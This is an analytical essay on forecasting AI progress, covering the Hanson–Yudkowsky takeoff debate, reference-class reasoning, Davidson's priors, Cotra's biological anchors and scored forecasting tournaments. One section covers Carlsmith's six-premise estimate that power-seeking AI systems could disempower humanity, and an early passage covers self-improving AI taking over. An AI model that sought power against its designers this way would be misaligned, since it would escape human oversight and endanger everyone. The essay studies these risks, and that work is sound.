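Hanson also used the past to argue that no single AI system would take over. He observed that those who started each new era had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than those who started the one before. Britain began the industrial revolution, for example, but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He suggested that people had become better at copying one another's ideas and more dependent on one another's trade. He expected both trends to continue, leaving only moderate inequality after the next transition.

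Hanson then looked for a past project that resembled a self-improving AI, and chose Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without overtaking other groups. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and asked why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

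### Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart flabbergasting. He thought of history as a sequence of processes that search for good designs. Natural selection designs animals and human brains design machines, but in both cases the search process itself hardly changes. Genes have only rarely altered how natural selection works, as with the invention of sex, and scientists have not rebuilt the human brain. Engelbart's mouse didn't improve his brain, but an AI system that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to design.

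Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes at a constant speed, the graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph becomes an exponential. A slightly more general equation covers both cases. Let x be a system's ability and suppose that it improves at the rate

dx/dt = k × x^p

Growth is linear if p = 0 and exponential if p = 1. If p is greater than 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means it grows explosively until something outside the equation stops it. If p is between 0 and 1, the system keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ability feeds back into research whenever p is above 0, so feedback alone doesn't show that there will be an explosion. Whether there is one depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

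Yudkowsky accepted that his theory supported only qualitative predictions. When Hanson suggested checking it against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought of doing so. The exchange is one of the clearest examples in the debate of how their reasoning styles differed.

He was more confident that trends can mislead when their causes change. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. In 2008 he was happy to extend the trend to 2015. But all the data came from chips designed by human engineers, and he saw no reason for the trend to stay the same once the engineers were machines thinking a million times faster.

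One reader replied that engineers already used computers to design chips, that each generation of chips took more computing to design than the last, and that the extra computing had only kept the doubling time from getting longer. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the feedback as entirely new, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's actual argument, because humans were still doing the slowest part of the work during the period the data covers.

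### Which comparisons to trust

Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to explain why he prefers causal reasoning. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. But someone who knew how the poison's molecules act on nerves and muscles could predict his death without ever having seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky argued that a theory about the parts of an AI system could likewise apply to that system even if nothing like the whole had ever existed.

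Hanson thought this was the wrong way to divide up the possibilities. He used the example of a hammer, which people might compare with other objects by weight when carrying it in a toolkit, or by colour when hanging it on a wall. Every prediction leaves out most details, so Hanson wanted to know whether a person's chosen concepts had worked before. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics, while Yudkowsky had worked out many of his concepts himself and few analysts had adopted them.

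Yudkowsky answered that Hanson needed a theory too, because putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category presumes that they have similar causes. Once they are grouped this way, the forecast follows almost automatically. I think Yudkowsky is right about the choice of category, but that doesn't make up for the fact that his own concepts, though built for this case, were largely untested. Economists had tested Hanson's concepts well, but under different conditions.

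In *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they trust unvetted concepts. He suggests trying each concept on known examples and checking whether related concepts lead to the same answer. *Test Near, Apply Far* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises an earlier Hanson post as advising against inventing concepts that apply only to distant things. Yudkowsky's concept of optimisation passes part of this test because he applied it to evolution and human invention, though fitting past events is easier than predicting new ones.

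The argument about speed continued between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that if someone can build an impressive machine now, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one earlier. Events could clearly prove his prediction wrong, though perhaps too late to matter. They also gave odds on whether an AI system would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, a test that would come sooner.

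### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky coined the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's list of past cases with a different list. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives three competing comparisons for superhuman AI. A blogger called taw compared belief in its arrival to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Hanson compared its arrival to jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the change from design by evolution to design by humans, events that would have made anyone who predicted more of the same look foolish.

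Whatever happens with AI, one of the forecasters can say afterward that their comparison was right. A sudden takeoff would fit the comparison to the origin of life, a speedup of the whole economy would fit the comparison to farming, and no change would fit the comparison to failed prophecies. Forecasters can't know in advance which comparison is right without some idea of what causes the outcome.

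Yudkowsky accepted the use of reference classes when a new case closely resembles past ones. Suppose a student plans to hand in an essay eight days early, but had similar plans for the last three essays and finished each a day or two before the deadline. We should expect the student to finish this one a day or so early too, and ignore their explanation of why this time is different. Predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. The experiments that favour the outside view mostly involve cases like this, so they provide little support for using it on an event that differs greatly from everything in the reference class.

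He later proposed that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs more from the members of a class than they differ from one another. This test is sensible, but a loose enough category can pass it. Animal brains, farms and factories are so unlike one another that AI may fit among them as well as any of them does. Such different cases are poor guides to one another, so a forecaster who uses them should give a very wide range.

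Hanson objected to the charge that he was trying to end the discussion, saying that he had spent months on Yudkowsky's arguments and had used much more than a single projection from past jumps. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't try to end debate, but pointed to the 2008 post, which had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception. A forecaster who dismisses every proposed difference as an excuse can't learn that the causes have changed.

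### The campaign against "outside view"

Kokotajlo changed his mind in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had noticed that people, including himself, used "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning. Some looked up how often similar events had happened, while others extended a trend, averaged several methods, deferred to a survey, or just felt that the prediction sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, yet people treated the other uses as if the research on reference classes supported them too.

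Kokotajlo had seen people move an estimate later on the grounds that forecasters tend to expect AI too soon. Calling this correction an outside view doesn't make it more reliable if its size comes from intuition and the forecaster hasn't considered biases in the other direction. He suggested that people instead name what they are doing, such as "trend extrapolation", "analogy" or "wild guess".

Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. They found it useful to have one word for reasoning from patterns and another for reasoning from mechanisms, a distinction close to the one between experience-led and theory-led reasoning. Kokotajlo did not object to any of the methods. He pointed out in the discussion that engineers had put people on the Moon by modelling how rockets work, with no earlier Moon landings to count. Asking forecasters to name their method seems worthwhile whether or not they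 give up the older terms, because a trend and a base rate can lead to opposite predictions.

### Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew a similar contrast in 2022 between two approaches to AI risk. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People who take the philosophy approach think about very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal to a disastrous extreme. Steinhardt finds neither approach satisfying, and argues in *More Is Different for AI* that most machine learning researchers underrate philosophy and that philosophers underrate data.

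Steinhardt argues that engineers who take their own approach seriously should give thought experiments considerable weight. Machine learning systems have changed in kind as well as degree as researchers made them larger, so past experience is itself a reason to expect more such changes and to doubt that future systems will resemble current ones. *More Is Different for AI* also recommends thought experiments as a "third anchor" alongside current AI systems and human beings, though each of the three has weaknesses.

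A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a post in the series, objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and that it showed such changes are hard to predict but not that philosophers predict them better. Steinhardt answered that he didn't think either approach was inferior. He thought researchers in his field relied about 95% on evidence and 5% on philosophy, and he preferred something closer to half and half. The objection still applies to the claim that thought experiments improve accuracy, since he offered no record of forecasts that used them. Thought experiments may still be useful for finding possibilities that no existing system has shown.

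### Counting seventy years without success

Forecasters who want to avoid theories and disputed comparisons can use the record of AI research itself. Suppose they treat each year since 1956, when the field got its name, as one attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do essentially any mental work people can. By 2026 they have 70 failures. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success after n failures. The probability that the next ten attempts all fail is then

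71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

so the probability of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or 12.3%.

This figure doesn't depend on any opinion about how AI works, but it does assume particular starting odds. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which few people today would defend as odds for 1956.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a more flexible version. He called its estimates "semi-informative priors" because they are based on general facts about a research effort, such as its age, but not on how well its machines work. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1 in 300, the chance after n failures is 1 in (300 + n), and the probability of success within ten years falls to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%.

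Davidson chose his starting values by looking at reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists had tried to build and famous conjectures that mathematicians had tried to prove. Kokotajlo cites this as an example of using the outside view with actual data. But the classes give different answers, and choosing among them is still reference class tennis, even though Davidson openly considered classes that favor each side.

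He also tried counting attempts by percentage increases in computing power instead of by years. If progress comes mainly from computing power, a year in which the largest training run grows tenfold should count for more than one in which it doesn't grow. The last row of this table uses doublings of computing power, with round figures invented for the example.

| How the forecaster counts | Laplace's rule | First attempt at 1 in 300 |
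|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 (70 past, 10 to come) | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Years since 2012 (14 past, 10 to come) | 40% | 3.1% |
| Doublings of computing power (70 past, 20 to come) | 22% | 5.1% |

The second row is for someone who thinks serious attempts began when neural networks started winning image recognition contests. That choice more than triples the answer under Laplace's rule but barely changes it under the other. Choosing a unit to count also means assuming something about what causes progress. Counting doublings helps if computing power drives progress, but if companies stopped building larger systems, this method would give no chance of success, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

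Davidson's central estimate across his versions was about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant it as a starting point for people to adjust with more specific evidence. The number of past failures to build AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that the best current systems already count as AGI. Ord uses a stricter definition, but for anyone who accepts the article's definition, the run of failures has ended.

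### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, made a much more detailed attempt in 2020. She wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training would take.

Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person takes roughly 10⁹ seconds to grow up and learn a profession, so one anchor was 10²⁴ calculations. At the other extreme was an anchor of about 10⁴¹ calculations, her estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in the evolution of humans. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which were based on how much computation it would take to train a neural network of roughly the brain's power. She combined the anchors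 into one probability distribution for the computation required using 2020 methods.

She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, that computation would get cheaper, and that companies would spend more on it. For each future year, she worked out the largest training run someone could afford and what share of her distribution fell below that size. This share was her probability that transformative AI would be affordable by then.

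Cotra estimated prices and spending from past trends, which is experience-led reasoning. She relied on theory when she assumed that enough computation, with methods broadly like those of 2020, would produce the required ability. She also relied on it to set the weights, since she could not use past frequencies to decide how much to trust evolution as a guide to training. Kokotajlo found that people described her model both as an outside view and as an inside view, so he put it on both of his lists.

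Her forecast was very wide, with a median of about 2050, more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. Much of this width comes from the anchors. If the effective computation that people can afford grows tenfold every three years, a requirement of 10⁴¹ is met 51 years after one of 10²⁴.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35%. By then she had a lower bar for transformative AI in mind, and she thought it more likely that systems could learn enough from training on short tasks. Progress had also continued without any clear sign that making systems larger was ceasing to improve them. The revision was large for two years, but the new median was well inside her original range, so she looked much less mistaken than she would have if she had published only a median.

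Yudkowsky rejected the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the brain's use of computation is very weak evidence of how much an AI system will need, because the two use it so differently. He had once made similar estimates himself but gave them up well before his debate with Hanson. Cotra's wide distribution doesn't fully answer this objection to the anchors. It covers uncertainty about which anchor is right, but she also needed some doubt about whether any of them was relevant. Tetlock's experts made a cruder form of this mistake when they reported what would happen if their worldview was correct.

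### Carlsmith's six premises

A 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, shows how theory-led reasoning can lead to a low probability. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
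|---|---|
| People will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They will permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
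| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. To reach 90%, he would have needed to give each premise about 98% on average. A valid deduction can have an improbable conclusion if the person making it is honest about how uncertain the premises are.

Critics thought Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of six premises would produce a low number almost regardless of the facts. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, raised this objection in 2021, and Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". The critics argued that people are reluctant to give any premise 98%, so each extra premise lowers the total. If Carlsmith had set each of his six probabilities at nine-tenths of its correct value, the right answer would have been nearly 10%. People also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge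 a later one. Unsafe systems may be much more likely to disempower humanity in a world where they have already done enormous damage than they seem today. A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster, so the estimate leaves out the others.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, however many premises there are, if each probability is right given the earlier premises. Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse a version with only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith's first two premises multiply to 52% and his other four to about 10%, so grouping them doesn't change his answer. But a person asked for a single probability for the last four together might give a different number. Someone who says 30% ends up with 16%, and then has to explain which of Carlsmith's four probabilities is wrong.

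A forecaster can overlook a doubtful step in a short argument or exaggerate small doubts in a long one. Whether the estimate is too high or too low also depends on how the forecaster divides up the question. Tetlock's experts considered many alternative ways for Canada to break up and gave them probabilities that were too high in total. Someone who considers many steps that must all happen may give the outcome too low a probability. A forecaster who suspects either error can answer the question as a whole, then in parts, and look for the reason if the answers differ.

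Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Both numbers are low, but a low number isn't automatically a cautious one.

### When each style should do better

Experience-led reasoning should do better when there are many comparable cases with the same causes, as there are for some questions about AI. For example, a forecaster can estimate whether a company will finish a data centre on time by looking up how late others were, without needing a view about machine intelligence. Trends are also a good guide while their causes stay the same, which is usually a safer assumption over two years than over thirty.

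Theory-led reasoning has the advantage when a well-tested theory applies to a new kind of case. The engineers who planned the Moon landings had no earlier landings to learn from, but they used laws of motion that people had tested on cannonballs, planets and satellites. No theory of AI progress has a comparable record. Some claims, such as that larger training runs usually improve performance, have passed narrower tests and deserve more trust on questions close to those tests.

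Past experience is hardest to apply when there is a structural break, meaning that the causes behind the old data stop operating or new ones take over. If AI systems replace the people doing AI research, the past rate of progress may no longer be much help. But forecasters still have to judge whether and when the break will happen. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson reminds readers of the dotcom boom, when investors heard that the old rules no longer applied. How often such claims have proved right in the past is itself a base rate that forecasters can use.

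A break from past patterns does not make an untested theory reliable. Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a break was the first molecule that could copy itself, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from a lifeless universe. He admitted that, had he been watching, he might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop. A detailed enough causal theory would have let an observer predict birds and squirrels, but no observer would have had one.

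If AI could break from past trends and the available theories are untested, forecasters of both styles should give wide ranges. Ord argues that wide ranges are warranted because well-informed people disagree so much, and his own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reasons in much more detail about mechanisms, but his 80% range for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work still runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then.

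## Tournaments that scored predictions about AI

Contests with deadlines can show whether people who forecast AI give wide enough ranges and whether they expect too much or too little progress. Since 2021, several contests have scored predictions made a year or more ahead. Most used benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI systems. In the best-known contests, AI systems improved faster than most forecasters expected, but the results are weaker evidence about why this happened than people often claim.

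### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher who contrasted engineers with philosophers, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people win money for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The third tested how well systems recognise videos, and the fourth tested how well they recognise pictures altered to fool them.

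| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives four independent 90% ranges has only about a 5% chance of missing on two or more. But these misses weren't independent, because both came from faster progress in language models.

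The miss on MATH also depended on a single announcement. Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the contest's first deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Giving a jump like this almost no probability was still a mistake. But when progress comes in jumps, one deadline is a poor test of whether forecasters misjudge its average pace.

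Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters could be excused because the prizes came to about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide some ranges could be. Neither excuse applies to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which he paid about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, but Minerva passed 50% four years earlier.

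The contest's longer-range forecasts were also too low. The median forecast on MATH for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that such fast progress seemed wild to him. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed in January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

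*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's experiment. For the first year, the record only partly supports this, because the machine learning researchers had not written down any probabilities. Steinhardt thought most of them would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but he based this on his own expectations and on conversations with colleagues. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were far too hard for AI systems.

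### Trends and causes in the second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 so that he could be scored too. He spent an hour on them with his research group, and his *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning. The group extended the recent trend in each benchmark, then looked at how progress on other benchmarks had slowed after early gains. It also listed specific ways researchers might improve the models and estimated how much each would add.

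The trend on MATH was 2.9 percentage points a month, and Steinhardt guessed that progress might continue at 60% of that speed. For MMLU, he used a trend of 1.2 points a month and 75% of that speed. He started MMLU from 74.2%, which he calculated researchers could reach by combining the strengths of two existing models.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend continues at full speed | 85% | 89% |
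| Trend slows | 71% | 85% |
| Listed improvements added up | 64% or more | 79% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The slowed trend came closest both times, missing by less than two points. It was an experience-led estimate, based on the history of the benchmark itself and of other benchmarks. The list of improvements relied more on a causal account of what makes models better, and it was too low on MMLU. Two results are too few to show that trends work better in general. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules, which disqualified one method because its developers had trained on forbidden data. That method would have added about ten points.

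Steinhardt's final forecasts combined these estimates with a small chance that nobody would publish a better model. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well within what he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The MATH result fell within the Hypermind forecasters' range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it.

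Steinhardt later found that he had identified most of the right causes but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. A forecaster can therefore score well with a partly wrong account of what drives progress.

Even the successful forecasters underestimated progress over longer periods. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for the MATH benchmark was 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. The 94.8% result came before mid-2025, although the two Metaculus questions may have had slightly different rules.

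### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether arguments could bring experts and skilled generalists closer together on much larger questions. It published its report in July 2023. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates.

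The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated and forecast again. In the last stage, participants could read another team's arguments before making their final revisions. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

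The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers. They also rewarded explanations that helped other people forecast better.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed these last two figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He warned that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well, so all of these numbers might be too high or too low.

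Medians also hide wide disagreement within each group. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of 2030 at 0.0001%, but individual answers at the first stage ranged from 0 to 21.9%. A forecast of exactly 0 implies that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, although some of the zeros may have come from rounding.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the tournament, which was that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge. They did not converge on AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. If each group had treated the other as equally reliable and moved to the geometric mean of their forecasts,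 both would have ended at about 1.1%.

This could happen without either side thinking badly of the other. Over four months of debate, the participants heard plenty of arguments but saw almost no new events that could show whose view of AI was right. A superforecaster could find an argument about AI clever and still think that clever arguments for catastrophe have usually failed, while an expert could agree that they have and reply that the earlier ones weren't about machines that might outthink people.

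The incentives may also have weakened the pressure to converge, since participants can do well at reciprocal scoring by predicting other people's answers without believing them. The participants who scored best on this measure tended to give low probabilities of AI catastrophe. That could be a sign of good judgement, but people whose own views are near the middle of a group also find the middle easier to guess.

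### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
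| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also given odds on the olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' probability of 8.6% was better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but both groups thought the result unlikely. Metaculus forecasters answered a similar question in mid-2022. After Minerva's score came out, their median forecast moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI systems took only three.

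The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so these results do not show that the experts were better forecasters overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

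Climate technology helps explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Both groups expected it to improve much faster than it did, and the experts were further off.

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

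The experts predicted more technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The experts were more accurate about AI, where change came quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, where it came slowly. Experts may tend to overestimate progress in their own field because they see every promising project in it, but people with that tendency will still sometimes be right when progress is fast. The AI results alone therefore don't show that experts are better at judging when to expect change.

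The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

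Trend formulas had also beaten Tetlock's political experts. But the institute points out that many of its questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours both formulas. A formula that predicted no change would have done badly on the four AI outcomes, so its good overall score is no reason to use it for AI.

### Wrong direction or too little width

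A forecaster can miss because her whole range is in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. If AI repeatedly does better than the middle of her range, she should shift her forecasts towards faster progress. If results fall outside her ranges on both sides, she should widen them, because shifting them all towards faster progress would improve some forecasts and worsen others.

The middle of the Hypermind range of 40% to 60% for MATH in 2025 was more than 40 points too low, and the forecast gave little probability to any score near the actual one. A forecaster with the same median and a range of 25% to 97% would still have expected too little progress, but that result would not have shown she was overconfident.

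Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, reviewed forecasts that visitors had made on his website and found that people were overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow. Overconfidence is different from underprediction, so this finding is not further evidence that AI always moves faster than people expect.

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, and other signs of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 forecasters. The survey was partly meant to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research. People who choose to answer such a survey may follow AI more closely, and expect more from it, than superforecasters in a general tournament.

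One participant overestimated some changes and underestimated others. She was roughly right about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, and she expected the public to care about AI somewhat more than it did. But she predicted that AI companies' annual revenue would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion may have been too low. A friend of hers estimated that revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, which would mean that it grew nearly fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold and that her forecast of growth was less far off.

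AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, but not all of the forecasts can be scored until the year ends. Some forecasters have already reported misses. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January forecast for the length of software tasks AI systems could complete already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She decided that this prediction was wrong, though the matter later proved more ambiguous than she had assumed.

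Early scoring like this overstates the proportion of misses, because forecasts that something won't happen in 2026 can't be confirmed until the year ends. Cotra partly avoided this bias by reviewing all ten of her qualitative predictions, including those that had not been proven wrong.

Older questions also give a less one-sided picture. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier check of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon. Forecasters' errors on MATH and MMLU became famous partly because they were large, and may not be typical of AI questions as a whole.

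### The moving date for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus forecasters also predict when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI". In August 2025 their median was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though AI systems had improved a great deal. At first this looks as if forecasters had overpredicted change and then corrected themselves.

However, the passage of time accounts for 11 of the 16 months by which the median moved. If people think an event has the same chance of happening each month, their median moves one month later for every month that passes without it, and 11 months passed between the two forecasts. The earlier median was 20 months away when forecasters gave it, and the later one was 25 months away, so forecasters added only about five months to the expected wait. April 2027 is still in the future, so nobody can yet say that the earlier forecast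 was wrong.

The question's wording could explain the other five months. It requires a single system to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The system must also explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, and pass a version of the Turing test at the level of the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest that is no longer held. AI developers have little reason to put one system through all these tests. A forecaster might therefore believe that a system could pass them now or soon, but still expect a long wait before anyone demonstrates it.

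But the median alone can't show how many forecasters reason this way. Some may have moved their date because they think AI systems still learn video games too slowly. Metaculus could distinguish the two explanations by asking separately when a system will be able to meet the conditions and when someone will demonstrate it.

Superforecasters' predictions in the persuasion tournament show even more clearly how much definitions matter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post on the tournament's results, reports that they saw a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would have a similarly large effect. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output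 would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

These answers are consistent with one another, since a system could satisfy Bostrom without transforming the economy. But superforecasters would seem fairly bullish about AI to someone who saw only the first answer and deeply sceptical to someone who saw only the last. Comparing two groups' AI timelines is therefore of little use unless both groups answered the same question.

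### Did base rates cause the underprediction?

The tournaments provide little direct support for a popular explanation of these results, which is that superforecasters relied on the low base rate of dramatic change while AI experts understood what was coming. The explanation does fit what the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters. If true, it would also reverse Tetlock's finding, because experience-led reasoning would have caused the error.

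The tournaments compared superforecasters with experts, but none sorted people by how they reasoned. Either group could use trends, theories or comparisons with the past. Hypermind's forecasters use many methods, including base rates and trend extrapolation, and Steinhardt wondered in 2021 how they had reached their forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

A suitable base rate might have helped the forecasters in 2021 anticipate the jump in MATH scores. After Steinhardt published the first results, a reader suggested looking at how quickly scores rise once researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The best MATH score rose from about 7% to 50% in roughly the same time. LAMBADA is weak evidence because it is a single example chosen afterwards, and a forecaster who compared MATH with slower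 kinds of technological progress would have missed the jump.

Some of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts may come from differences in their knowledge of recent AI results. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva scored that summer. Many of them may not have heard of Minerva when they answered, while AI experts were more likely to know about it. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. This argument is also experience-led, with earlier AI forecasts as the reference class.

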